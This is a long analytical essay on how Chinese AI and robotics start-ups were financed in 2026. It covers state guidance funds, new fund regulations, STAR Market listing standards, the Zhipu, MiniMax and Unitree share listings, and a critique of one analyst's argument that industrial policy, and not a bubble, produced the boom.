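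The state's share was lower still for the money that reached companies. Caixin Global (2024) put state capital at 57% of venture and private equity investment in the first half of 2023. This is the most relevant of these measures, but it is three years old and covers all industries. PitchBook found government-linked investors in only about one in seven AI deals in 2025, but state funds could still have supplied much of the money if they preferred large deals.

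None of these figures measures the state's share of the 2026 AI boom. The 90% figure probably overstates that share, because it covers only money that investors commit to funds. When Tencent buys shares in a start-up with its own cash, the purchase is part of the boom but does not appear in the fundraising data.

Foreign investors also returned to some of the largest deals. In Tng and George's data, rounds with a foreign participant made up 21.6% of AI deal value in early 2026, up from 7.1% in 2025, but only 2.9% of deals, or about eight rounds. The foreign investors may have supplied only a small part of each round. American investors still faced legal risks. In October the United States issued its first fine under the outbound investment rules, over a Chinese robotics deal (Peng 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

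### Document No. 54

The State Council's Document No. 54, issued on 5 June 2026, is likely to increase the state's share of fund management. It covers all private investment funds, an industry with 23 trillion yuan of assets. Only part of that goes to start-ups. Venture and private equity funds have invested 4.7 trillion yuan in new industries, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026). Reuters' *China to tighten oversight of private investment funds* (2026) reports that the securities regulator said it wanted to remove bad actors and encourage patient capital for technology.

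A new manager must now pass a joint review before it can register as a company. Shenzhen, Zhejiang, Hainan and some other places had already tried this. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, explains that the document extends the review nationwide and allows only provincial authorities and those of five named cities to carry it out. This prevents a county eager for investment from approving a manager by itself.

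This makes things difficult for independent teams, according to Caixin Global. Reviewers ask a new manager who its limited partners will be and which companies it plans to back, but limited partners don't want to commit until they know regulators will approve the manager. A team set up by a state-owned company avoids the problem because its parent supplies the money. After approving no managers in June, regulators approved four in July, most of them tied to state logistics and manufacturing groups.

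The decline in independent managers began before the document. In 2024 there was about one new registration for every eight cancellations. Caixin Global reports one for every 18 in the first half of 2026, and most of that period came before the new rules.

Wang Jinghua explains that a county with a real need for a new government fund must ask the government above it for permission. In principle, provinces may not add a fund where a similar one exists. Caixin Global reports that counties will supply money as limited partners while city-level specialists choose the investments. It also reports that local governments are phasing out fixed reinvestment requirements and will judge a fund more broadly, for example by whether it fits into local supply chains or brings in skilled people. Our robot maker's investors would no longer have to count every yuan spent in the city, but a new factory there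 would still help the fund manager's evaluation.

Document No. 54 also promises rules on the buyback agreements that have put many founders in debt. If the rules limit what a founder can owe, they could help start-ups more than another long-term national fund would. The existing clauses remain in force until regulators write the rules.

The document could reduce herding or increase it. Fewer county funds should mean fewer duplicate robot factories. But if the remaining money goes through a smaller number of large, state-backed managers, fewer people will be able to back a company that the others have overlooked.

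### The largest rounds

Private technology companies matter most as investors in the largest deals. In October 2026, when funding elsewhere was cooling, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. Peng cites reports that the round might reach $15 billion, or about 100 billion yuan. That would be more than the 60 billion yuan in the National AI Industry Investment Fund, and about as much as the finance ministry put into the 20-year national venture capital guidance fund.

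According to one of the reports Peng cites, DeepSeek was considering doubling the round to $15 billion. Half of that is about 50 billion yuan, roughly the size of the round counted in the first half of the year. The October deal may therefore be an expansion of that earlier round, in which case adding the two would count the first 50 billion yuan twice.

Chen counts the Chinese state among the investors in DeepSeek, Zhipu, Unitree and CXMT. But a state fund appears on the shareholder list whether it supplied 1% of a round or half of it, so we cannot tell from its presence who paid for the boom or who set the price. Tng and George give the amounts of the January 2026 rounds of Moonshot and StepFun but do not name the investors.

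Investors valued several model developers almost identically in 2024. Moonshot raised money in February at a valuation of $2.5 billion, MiniMax raised $654 million in March at just under $2.6 billion, and Baichuan raised $689 million in July at just under $2.8 billion. By January 2026 Moonshot's valuation had quadrupled, while Baichuan had no later round among the largest deals. Investors in 2024 seem to have paid a standard price for a leading Chinese model developer because they could not yet tell which would succeed.

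Caixin Global calls the resulting market a "dumbbell". Officials tell state funds to invest early and in small companies, which crowds money into first funding rounds, while other money goes into billion-yuan deals for the AI leaders. A company that has a working product and needs money to expand attracts few investors unless it is in a fashionable field.

PitchBook's figures support this account better for large deals than for small ones. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, so any crowding in small deals either began in 2026 or was in seed rounds, which PitchBook counts separately.

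### Why investors crowd into the same companies

Herding often begins with an official signal. When a ministry names an industry as a priority, provinces and cities add it to their funds' instructions to show that they follow national policy. Founders then start companies in that industry because money is available. On 8 July 2026, for example, Xi Jinping urged financial firms to invest early and for the long term in small companies and in "hard technology", which includes fields such as chips and robotics. Few state fund managers would want to justify departing from such guidance.

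Private investors have commercial reasons to invest alongside the state. According to Kwan, these include subsidies, land, official certifications and connections to local governments. In many funds, the private limited partners also get paid first. Suppose a fund has 600 million yuan from the state and 400 million from private investors, and gets back only 500 million from its companies. If all investors shared the loss in proportion to their investment, the private investors would receive 200 million. Under the arrangement Kwan describes, they first receive their full 400 million, then an agreed return from the remaining 100 million, and the state gets what is left.

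The fund has lost half its money but its private investors have lost nothing, so they have much less reason to object when the manager pays too much for a popular company. Governments offer these terms to attract cautious investors to risky projects. The terms may well do that, but they also remove one of the few checks on price that private investors could have provided.

Investors can also herd without instruction from the state. AI had been an official priority since 2017, but it was an American product, ChatGPT, that set off China's rush to build large language models. By mid-2023 the country had at least 130 of them. When TMTPost interviewed seven leading investors in 2025, the consensus was that fewer than 200 founders were worth pursuing, all from the world's top AI companies. If every fund wants the same 200 people, prices will rise even without government involvement. Peng mentions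 a former core engineer on Tencent's AI model who was seeking a valuation of several hundred million dollars for his new company in October 2026.

Governments created guidance funds partly to take risks that private investors avoided. Caixin Global argues that the funds now compete with other investors for the same AI companies and push up valuations. Wu Xiaopeng, an executive at the state-owned Guoxin Fund, said that most of the fund's projects were related to AI and warned that "emotion is running ahead of evidence". His warning has some credibility because he had no obvious reason to criticize his own investments. When a manager keeps buying despite such doubts, the purchase alone doesn't show whether the aim is to build an industry or to sell to a later investor at a higher price.

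### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are a useful case because the official signal can be dated to November 2023, when the industry ministry published national guidelines describing them as a potentially disruptive technology. Wang reports that provincial and city governments soon issued their own plans and set up funds for humanoid robots, and that more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years.

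Companies in embodied AI, which covers humanoid robots and other machines that act in the physical world, raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 rounds in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026 they raised nearly 94 billion yuan, an average of 46.8 billion a quarter, according to ITjuzi figures in Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026). If ITjuzi's AI total includes these companies, they and DeepSeek together account for almost half of it.

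Funding fell to 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter. The total for the first nine months was still about 127 billion yuan, two and a half times the total for the same months of 2025, if the two years' counts are comparable.

Deals grew in size but not in number. The 610 rounds of 2025 came at a rate of about 200 a quarter and averaged about 82 million yuan each. The third quarter of 2026 had at least 185 rounds, averaging 180 million yuan. Some companies had probably grown and needed more money for factories, but others may have raised more simply because investors offered it.

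The order of events fits Wang's account, in which the state signals and investors follow, but it does not prove that the guidelines caused the boom. Much of the money arrived two years or more after the ministry published them, and investors may have been responding to better robots. A fair test would compare humanoids with a technology that improved as quickly but that no ministry had named, which would be hard to find.

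Unitree Robotics, one of the best-known robot makers, is an example of a company with both state and private investors. It started in Hangzhou in 2016 with a modest seed round and drew little attention for years. Soon after the ministry published its guidelines, Unitree raised just under 1 billion yuan. According to Wang, the investors included two state funds, Shenzhen Capital Group and the China Internet Investment Fund, and private companies such as Meituan.

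By its later Series C round, Unitree's shareholders also included a Beijing robotics fund, a Shanghai technology fund and the state-owned group CITIC. Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and the investment arm of the carmaker Geely had bought shares as well. So public funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen had all invested in a company based in a fourth city. These funds may have hoped that Unitree would open a branch or factory in their cities, but they may equally have wanted a share of a likely winner, as Tencent and Alibaba presumably did.

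After Unitree's robots danced on state television's Spring Festival Gala in early 2025, investors reportedly traded existing shares at prices that valued the company at more than 15 billion yuan. Those trades brought Unitree no money. When it later applied to list in Shanghai, it sought a valuation of 42 billion yuan, nearly three times as much.

The NDRC has told local governments to act "according to local conditions" and avoid duplicating each other's investments, but it also gives government funds higher scores for backing humanoid robots.

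### Three days to decide

Investors have described how prices rose so quickly. At a business forum in the summer of 2026, Cong Yonggang, who runs the venture arm of the conglomerate Fosun, said that investors used to negotiate with companies as buyers, but that companies now tell him what the price will be if he signs within three days, seven days or a month.

Suppose our robot maker asks 20 yuan a share from an investor who signs within three days, 22 yuan within a week and 25 yuan within a month. An investor who spends the month testing the robots pays 25% more for the same shares, and may find none left. Investors can reasonably decide to skip the testing, especially if they expect to resell soon.

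Benjamin Zhou of the venture firm Jinqiu Capital said that some companies he had backed were pursuing two or three funding rounds at the same time, although their businesses had changed little. If a robot maker sells 5 million shares to one fund at 20 yuan each, then sells another 5 million to another investor at 30 yuan a few weeks later, the first fund's 100 million yuan stake becomes worth 150 million on paper. The fund can then show its limited partners a 50% gain when it asks them for more money, even if the robot maker's business hasn't changed.

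Zhou said this could be a healthy bubble because the money develops the industry and rewards early investors. Yuan Bing, the chairman of TCL Capital, argued that a bubble in a young industry is a sign of life and that inactivity would be much worse. They may be right about the industry, but both men invest for a living and gain when prices rise, and their argument offers little to those who buy last. A price that rises by half while the business stays the same is also close to what we would expect in a bubble. The best argument for Zhou's view is that a start-up's prospects can improve without any change inside it, for example when a rival proves that customers will pay.

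Alan Song, the managing partner of SoftBank China Capital, told the same forum that once a company's valuation has risen far enough, his firm needs to sell at least some of its shares to return cash to its limited partners. If the robot maker's price reaches 50 yuan, our fund can recover its 100 million yuan by selling 2 million of its 5 million shares and keep the other 3 million, while the new buyer takes on much of the risk.

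Selling early makes sense for a manager whose limited partners have waited years for cash, but it is expensive if the company turns out to be the one whose 27-fold growth pays for all the failures. A manager who sells 40% of such a stake either needs the money badly or doubts that the price will last. This supports the venture capitalist's remark to Wang that investors are hurrying to sell, though Song presented selling early as ordinary good management.

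Song also said that his firm looks for companies that can keep a technological lead of one to three years. Chinese AI companies have recently taken nearly ten years to reach an exit, so most will need several such leads in a row or a much earlier buyer. Cong asks his team to name possible buyers before investing. He assumes that any company it backs may have to be sold because listing is so hard, though the stock exchanges had already begun to make listing easier when he said this.

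## Stock exchanges open to unprofitable AI companies, June 2025 to August 2026

The Chinese government controls the listing rules that determine whether a fund can sell its shares in a company to the public. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) sets the conditions, and each exchange checks applicants against them. When the CSRC restricted listings in August 2023, many funds lost their best exit and turned to buyback claims. Opening an exchange to robot makers restores that exit, and a fund that expects to sell to the public in three years can pay more for a robot maker's shares today. The government can therefore draw money into an industry without spending its own. The cash comes from the households and institutions that later buy the shares.

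The timing fits this account. Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reports that reopened listings and easier trading in Hong Kong restored investors' hopes of an exit in 2025, the year before the funding boom.

### The fifth listing standard

The STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, had 609 companies worth 13.6 trillion yuan in mid-June 2026, according to the exchange's weekly figures. Most of its listing standards require profits or substantial revenue, but the fifth requires neither. Companies qualify under it through their market value and research, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). A company's main product must have state approval, a large potential market and some results.

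These conditions suit drug developers, because clinical trials show how far a product has come. In June 2025 the CSRC said it would extend the standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and flying taxis. It also created a separate tier on the board for growing technology companies.

The extension was slow to reach AI developers. The exchange accepted 49 STAR Market applications in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier (杨, 2026, *上半年IPO申报放量升温 科创赛道扩容与从严审核并行*). Of the applicants, 24 were unprofitable, but only seven used the fifth standard, all of them in biomedicine or medical engineering. The other 17 presumably had enough revenue to qualify another way. The board was therefore already open to companies with losses, but model developers lacked an official definition of progress for a product that has no clinical trials.

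Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, announced the change on 17 June 2026 at a finance conference in Shanghai, and the exchange published a 15-article guideline the same day. Trivium China's *Shanghai’s STAR Market welcomes AI model company IPOs* (2026) calls the guideline a draft, but Lexis China's *SSE Issues the Fifth Listing Standard of the STAR Market* (2026) reports that it took effect on the day of issue.

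A model developer needs an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan ($591 million), according to Shen (2026) in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's explanatory note, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号》起草说明*, sets out the other conditions. At least one of the company's models must be on the market and in large-scale use. The company must have a clear technological advantage, a prominent position in the industry and a definite plan for making money. It also needs the state approvals for offering its models to the public and must follow the rules on data, national security and technology exports.

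The market value test excludes few well-known developers. Moonshot's $10 billion valuation in January 2026, for example, was about 17 times the minimum. The requirement for a prominent position excludes far more, since only a handful of China's many developers can rank near the top. Exchange officials decide which developers meet this requirement, and choosing which companies in a favoured industry may raise money from the public is a very direct form of industrial policy.

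The market value test also makes it easier to list when prices are high. On the same day, the exchange amended its rules to support companies in robotics and several other fields. If our robot maker meets every other condition, it cannot apply at its early valuation of 2 billion yuan, but it can after the later round at 6 billion. The test has worked as intended if the company's robots improved between the two rounds. But if investors merely became more excited, a bubble has helped the company qualify and allowed its early backers to sell their shares.

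Another condition is similarly circular. The exchange treats investment by experienced professional institutions as an important sign of a company's standing, so a venture fund that buys into a developer improves both the developer's chance of listing and its own chance of selling. Relying on the fund's investment in this way is sensible if the fund examined the company carefully, but less so if it had three days to decide.

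Shenzhen's ChiNext board opened a stricter route to listing in April 2026. Companies need an expected value of 3 billion yuan, at least 200 million yuan of revenue in the latest year, and average annual revenue growth of at least 30% over three years. The robot maker Leju became the first applicant in May, and by the end of June eight companies had applied to raise a total of more than 19 billion yuan.

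杨 counts 242 listing applications accepted by China's three mainland exchanges in the first half of 2026, 198 of them in June. There were only 100 mainland listings in 2024, but acceptance just starts a review, and about 50 of the applicants had tried to list before. On 1 July the industry's association picked 21 applicants for on-site inspection. Even if all 242 succeed, they will be less than 2% of the companies in Lifeng Partners' estimate of stuck investments. The reopening helps investors in favoured industries much more than other investors.

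### Who wants to list in Shanghai

High valuations give companies a strong reason to choose the STAR Market. In mid-June the STAR 50 index traded at 95 times the previous year's earnings, even excluding loss-making companies, compared with 16.5 times for the main Shanghai index.

MiniMax said in late May that it was exploring a STAR Market listing, and in early June Zhipu announced plans to raise 15 billion yuan on the mainland. Both were already listed in Hong Kong. ModelBest, which grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory and makes models that run on users' devices, began pre-listing tutoring in August, according to Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026). In September DeepSeek reportedly hired four underwriters for a STAR Market listing, and a funding round valued it at close to 500 billion yuan, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash,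 Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026).

Some developers first have to move their legal domicile to China. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* reports that regulators have been guiding companies with offshore parents to become Chinese companies, and that Moonshot was considering this. A company that moves onshore also comes under the capital reduction rule, so its investors may press the founder harder if it then fails to list.

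### Shanghai's July plans

On 23 July 2026 Shanghai published 20 measures to help technology companies raise money. Nurmamat (2026) reports that the city would allow unprofitable companies in fields such as AI and nuclear fusion to go public. The city cannot do this alone, because the exchange answers to the CSRC. The measures, dated 30 June, only commit local and national bodies to push for more guidelines and to support companies that want to list.

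Shanghai has more influence over investment funds. It wants the venture arms of central state-owned companies to set up new funds with local guidance funds and private investors. These would invest in "choke point" technologies, which China struggles to obtain without foreign suppliers. Like local reinvestment requirements, such funds would be good evidence of industrial policy, but the measures give no sizes or dates for them.

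Several of the other measures would create buyers for investors who want to sell their stakes. Shanghai plans to study a fund that would finance secondary buyers, and wants to open its platform for trading fund stakes to sellers nationwide. It supports cornerstone funds, which agree before a company lists to buy a fixed amount of its shares. It also encourages banks and fund managers to offer savers more products that invest in technology shares. Companies that listed without profits and remain unprofitable would be able to raise more money from the market.

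If all this works, our robot maker's early investors could sell to a secondary fund before the listing, or to savers after it. Industrial planners have good reason to want such buyers, because a fund that cannot sell its stakes has no cash for the next start-up. These buyers would also let a bubble last longer, because each owner could be more confident of finding a buyer.

### Was Anthropic's Mythos a motive?

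Mythos, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 16 June 2026, the day before the Shanghai exchange issued its guideline, nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies met to discuss the risks Mythos posed to finance, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026). In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described officials' private fears about a model that China could not get. The timing makes the easier listing rules look like a response to Mythos, but it doesn't show that they were one.

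The evidence for this is weak. Stan and OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, which relies on unnamed sources, both describe a fear of cyberattacks, not a concern about how Chinese developers raise money. The June seminar was also about threats to finance, and the exchange is very unlikely to have written the guideline's 15 articles overnight. The exchange's explanatory note gives two other reasons for the guideline: the CSRC's reform of June 2025 and the national five-year plan of March 2026. The reform came ten months before Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, in April 2026.

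Chinese regulators would be unlikely to name an American company as their motive, so the absence of Mythos from the note is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them. Mythos may have made them hurry to finish rules they had already planned. Broader rivalry with the United States is a much better supported motive. Shen quotes the exchange's statement that large models had become "the focal point of global technological competition". By August ByteDance was reportedly building a rival to Mythos (Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026)).

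### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

The Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. On 29 May, Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993, more than 17 times their offer price, which briefly valued the company at over HK$880 billion ($112 billion). MiniMax closed that day at HK$840, more than four times its offer price.

Two weeks later Zhipu had fallen 45% from its high, to HK$1,097, and MiniMax had fallen 53%, to HK$396. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's main technology index fell by only 8.4% over the preceding month, so a general decline explains little of these falls. Investors were anticipating the end of the first lock-ups in early July.

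Lee reports in *From scarcity to execution* that only about 11.74 million Zhipu shares could trade freely before then. The company's value and share price at the May peak imply a total of about 440 million shares, so trading in less than 3% of the shares set the price of the whole company.

On 8 July the lock-up ended on another 25.68 million Zhipu shares, held by cornerstone investors. The number of tradable shares slightly more than tripled, to 37.42 million. At the offer price of about HK$117, that many shares would be worth roughly the $559 million that Zhipu raised, so cornerstone investors seem to have bought more than two-thirds of the offering.

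If investors as a group wanted to hold HK$23.4 billion of Zhipu shares whatever the price, each share would be worth HK$1,993 with 11.74 million available and HK$625 with 37.42 million. The real effect should be much smaller, because some cornerstone investors would keep their shares and a lower price would attract new buyers. Traders also knew the date in advance, so they could sell in June.

Zhipu's shares recovered. The company released a new model, GLM-5.2, in June, and by mid-July its shares had risen by more than 1,100% since the listing, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). They were then above their 12 June price, even though the number of tradable shares had tripled a week earlier. At times the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion), about the same as the carmaker BYD's.

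Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was about $106 million, so investors were paying about 1,200 times sales. Revenue had grown by 132% that year. At that rate, the multiple would take almost six years to fall to ten, provided the share price didn't rise. Zhipu was also losing more than four yuan for every yuan of revenue.

Lee attributes much of the price to scarcity. Investors who wanted to own a Chinese model developer had very few to choose from, and few shares were available in each. Unlike players in the flower game, investors may pay extra for a rare asset and intend to keep it. But the extra value disappears when similar companies list, and buyers in May already had reason to expect such listings.

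On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model it said came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 at a much lower price. Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days. News about a rival can justify a large fall when nobody knows which developer will win, so the fall alone does not prove there had been a bubble. Zhipu's earlier share price is harder to justify, since Chinese developers had been overtaking each other every few months.

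A week later, Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, reported that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months and was close to finishing a funding round at a valuation of just over $30 billion. If Moonshot lists, its investors will have a way to sell their shares, but Zhipu's shares will lose some of their scarcity value.

Zhipu's venture investors cannot sell their shares on the exchange until January 2027, because China's Company Law requires holders of shares issued before a listing to keep them for a year afterwards. Some of MiniMax's pre-listing investors could sell sooner, because the shares released on 9 July 2026 included some of theirs.

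The high share price was useful to Zhipu, however. At its offering valuation of $6.6 billion, raising another 15 billion yuan would have meant giving new investors about a quarter of the company. At the price of 12 June, even after the fall, it would have meant giving them 3% to 4%. A high share price therefore lets a company fund research and computing while giving up little ownership. This helps the industry whether or not the price is reasonable, but if it isn't, the buyers of the new shares bear the loss.

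### Unitree's first day

On 19 August 2026, Unitree became the first humanoid robot maker to list on the mainland. State and private funds had backed it before the listing. It sold 40.45 million shares, a tenth of the company, at 150.8 yuan each and raised about 6.1 billion yuan. The offer valued it at about 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), well above the 42 billion it had sought when it applied. The price was 219 times earnings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). Unitree was profitable, so it did not need the fifth standard.

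Individual investors placed 9.8 million orders in Unitree's IPO, for 5,526 times the shares available to them, according to an exchange filing cited in The Straits Times' *Unitree IPO 5,526 times subscribed by retail investors* (2026). China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026) puts demand at more than 8,000 times, possibly because it uses the number of shares set aside for individuals before the underwriters increased that allotment. Neither number is a good measure of confidence in robots, because Chinese investors pay for new shares only if they win some in a draw, so placing an order costs almost nothing.

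Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan, up 629%, which gave anyone who had won a single lot of 500 shares a paper gain of about 475,000 yuan. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026) reports that the company's value reached 444.9 billion yuan, about 1,600 times earnings and 260 times its 2025 revenue of 1.7 billion yuan.

On the optimistic assumption that Unitree's revenue grows 30-fold from 2025 to 2030, its opening price would be about nine times its 2030 sales. Xinhua cites a forecast that annual shipments of humanoid robots will grow about as much, to more than 510,000 by 2030. For its revenue to keep pace, Unitree would have to keep its share of roughly a third of the market, and robot prices would have to hold up while more than 150 Chinese manufacturers competed for buyers. Its revenue would have to almost double every year, but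 it grew by 49% in the first half of 2026.

The jump in Unitree's share price gave the company no extra money for research or factories. At the opening price, its new shares would have raised 44.5 billion yuan instead of 6.1 billion. The difference of about 38 billion went to the investors who received shares in the offering. Unitree probably could not have sold all 40 million shares at 1,100 yuan, but it could surely have charged more than 150.8. The listing was a much less effective way to fund an industry than Zhipu's plan to sell new shares after its price had risen.

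Unitree's listing did not give the state any cash. The Company Law's one-year rule bars the state investors that Wang names, such as Shenzhen Capital Group and the Beijing and Shanghai funds, from selling before August 2027, and some may have accepted longer lock-ups. A 1% stake in Unitree was worth 610 million yuan at the offer price and more than 4.4 billion at the opening price. To turn the larger sum into cash, a fund with that stake would have to find buyers at a similar price a year later, when many other shareholders could also sell. Unitree's earlier shareholders own nine times as many shares as the company sold in the offering, although the founder's shares are normally locked up for longer.

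## Leia Wang's argument of August 2026, step by step

Wang published her essay the month Unitree listed. Chinese investors who saw a bubble pointed to valuations rising faster than revenue, money crowding into a few fields, and the closure of tens of thousands of AI companies. Wang grants that the market may be about to correct itself, but thinks it more likely that industrial policy produced these signs. Her argument has six steps.

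1. Foreign and private investors retreated after 2018, and state money came to dominate the funding of young companies.
2. The state passes this money down through regional funds, cities and private managers. Each adds short-term demands, so money meant to wait 20 years arrives with a demand for returns in three to five.
3. When Beijing names a priority, local governments, private funds and founders all move into it, and the money ends up in a few fields.
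4. Those fields fill with similar companies that have more capacity than customers. The result is involution (*nei juan*), in which the companies compete ever harder for shrinking returns.
5. Many investors lose their money, but prices fall, the technology spreads through the economy, and the surviving companies look for customers abroad.
6. The system therefore wastes capital on individual companies and still builds industries that can compete worldwide.

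Wang then argues that if Chinese AI companies have enough money but too few customers at home, measures such as the American outbound investment rule will slow them only slightly. Wang therefore advises foreign governments that want to shape the industry's growth to limit access to their own markets instead.

Wang relies on published figures and on her interviews in China, mostly with people she doesn't name. The interviews are good evidence for the claim about impatience, because these people know the deadlines in their contracts. They are much weaker evidence that overcapacity builds industries, since nobody she spoke to could have seen what Chinese AI would look like without the state. She bases that claim mostly on the history of electric vehicles.

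### Who started the rush into language models

State money dominates Chinese venture funds, but even in Wang's account, the American company OpenAI set off the rush to build AI models by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. By mid-2023, Chinese companies had released at least 130 models, about 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Chinese commentators call this the Hundred Model War (*bai mo da zhan*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government also responded to ChatGPT, prioritizing economic stimulus and flexible rules to help Chinese companies catch up.

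DeepSeek is an awkward case for Wang's argument. It was an offshoot of a hedge fund when it released the models that made it famous in early 2025. Its first outside funding round came more than a year later, and included the National AI Fund, according to Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, in The Innovator's *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*. If state venture money had been essential to the industry, we would expect its best-known developer to have needed some earlier. Alibaba and the food delivery company Meituan, both large private businesses, also develop leading models in-house.

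There is also statistical evidence that the technology itself drew people in. In *AI as “Co-founder”*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used Chinese company registrations to the end of 2024 to compare small areas that had many people with AI skills before ChatGPT with those that had few. After ChatGPT's release, new companies surged in the skilled areas, and all of the increase came from small firms. They put the effect at 6% of all new companies in the country. But they were studying whether AI makes it cheaper to start a business of any kind, so most of these firms probably don't build models. Areas with many AI specialists may also have had more state funds, which could explain some of the increase.

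Private investors had their own reasons to buy. In *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, thinks Americans misunderstand what drives Chinese AI companies. In *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, Dina (2026) says American pressure fuelled the boom. Neither explanation excludes state influence, because a founder who only wants to get rich will still choose a field that the government is funding.

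Official signals explain more about robots and data centres than about language models. Beijing's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan was meant to move heavy computing work to western provinces with cheap electricity. In 2023 and 2024 developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects, many of them outside the west. Local governments had evidently understood that Beijing wanted computing power, but many wanted it built in their own areas.

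### The 80,000 closed companies

Wang writes that people who see a bubble cite roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered "in the past two years". The number appears to predate that period. It matches a count by the Chinese outlet TMTPost that *Nearly 80,000 Chinese AI-related Firms Disappear Since ChatGPT Launch* (Sun, 2024) reported two years before Wang's essay.

TrendForce's *AI Bubble in China* (2024) gives the exact figure as 78,612 companies. They had registered between 30 November 2022 and 29 July 2024, and by the end of that period they had deregistered or had an "abnormal" status, which does not necessarily mean they had closed. They made up 8.9% of the 878,000 AI-related companies that registered in those 20 months.

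That is not a high failure rate. Sun cites an estimate that small and medium-sized Chinese businesses last three to five years on average, and the smallest two and a half. If companies had registered evenly over the 20 months and closed at a steady rate, about 15% would have closed by the end with an average life of five years, and about 27% with an average life of two and a half. Owners don't always deregister a failed company promptly, so the true failure rate was probably above 8.9%, but the count is not evidence that AI companies were failing unusually fast.

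Most of them probably weren't what a venture investor would call AI companies. The same count included 1.8 million AI-related companies in operation, while the industry ministry recognised about 4,500. By 2025 the ministry's number had passed 6,000, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). So the closed companies outnumber the industry, as the ministry defines it, by about thirteen to one.

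Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026) lists at least 29 robotics companies that have failed or stopped operating since 2025, including one that lasted eight months. Most had raised several rounds of funding from prominent investors. More than 150 manufacturers make humanoid robots alone, so the robot industry's shake-out had barely begun by November 2026. Founders were also still entering other parts of the AI industry. China gained 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026).

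### Idle data centres and scarce computing

Wang's main evidence of overcapacity in AI is that many data centres have stood idle since the 2023 boom or run at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. She also quotes Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, who called the Hundred Model War "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Li said in 2024 that more than 200 Chinese models had hardly any users.

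By early 2026, however, developers were short of computing power. CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026) reports that Zhipu doubled some of its prices in February, when demand for its new flagship model exceeded its computing capacity, and raised prices again in April. Baidu and Alibaba also raised prices, with Alibaba charging 5% to 34% more for AI computing. Tencent increased the price of two of its models by more than 400%, according to Caixin Global (2026).

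China can have idle data centres and a computing shortage at the same time. A data centre may be too far from its users, or its chips may be too old for the newest models, and American export controls keep China from buying the best replacements. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *China scaling AI like platform company*, describe a national computing grid that the industry ministry is building to connect scattered data centres and ease the shortage. The grid could bring remote centres into use, but not those whose chips are too old.

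The shortage weakens Wang's link between overcapacity and exports, because China may have had too many models and data centres but didn't have too much useful computing. A car factory running at half capacity can make extra cars for foreign buyers at little more than the cost of parts and labour, but a model developer without spare chips has to turn away a customer in Shanghai to serve one in Singapore.

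### What happened to prices

Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Other companies' software usually connects to a model through an application programming interface (API). Wang writes that API prices fell by more than 90% during the Hundred Model War, and that this encouraged much heavier use. Customers of Chinese public clouds used 536.7 trillion tokens between January and June 2025, almost five times as many as in all of 2024.

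That is about ten times as many tokens per month. If the price also fell to a tenth, customers were spending roughly as much as before, and developers were processing ten times as many tokens for the same revenue. This fits Wang's account of a technology that spreads while its makers struggle. But the amount of useful work need not have risen tenfold. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, points out in The Wire China that the same model can be efficient or very wasteful, depending on how people use it.

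After the increases of early 2026, prices fell again. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May. An industry insider quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) said DeepSeek was charging close to the cost of the electricity. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI for less* that analysts expected further cuts as models became more alike and cheaper to run. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that by November some Chinese developers had cut prices by as much as 99% in six months, while at least one was charging as much as the leading American companies. Some had started charging more during busy hours, which a company with idle capacity would have little reason to do.

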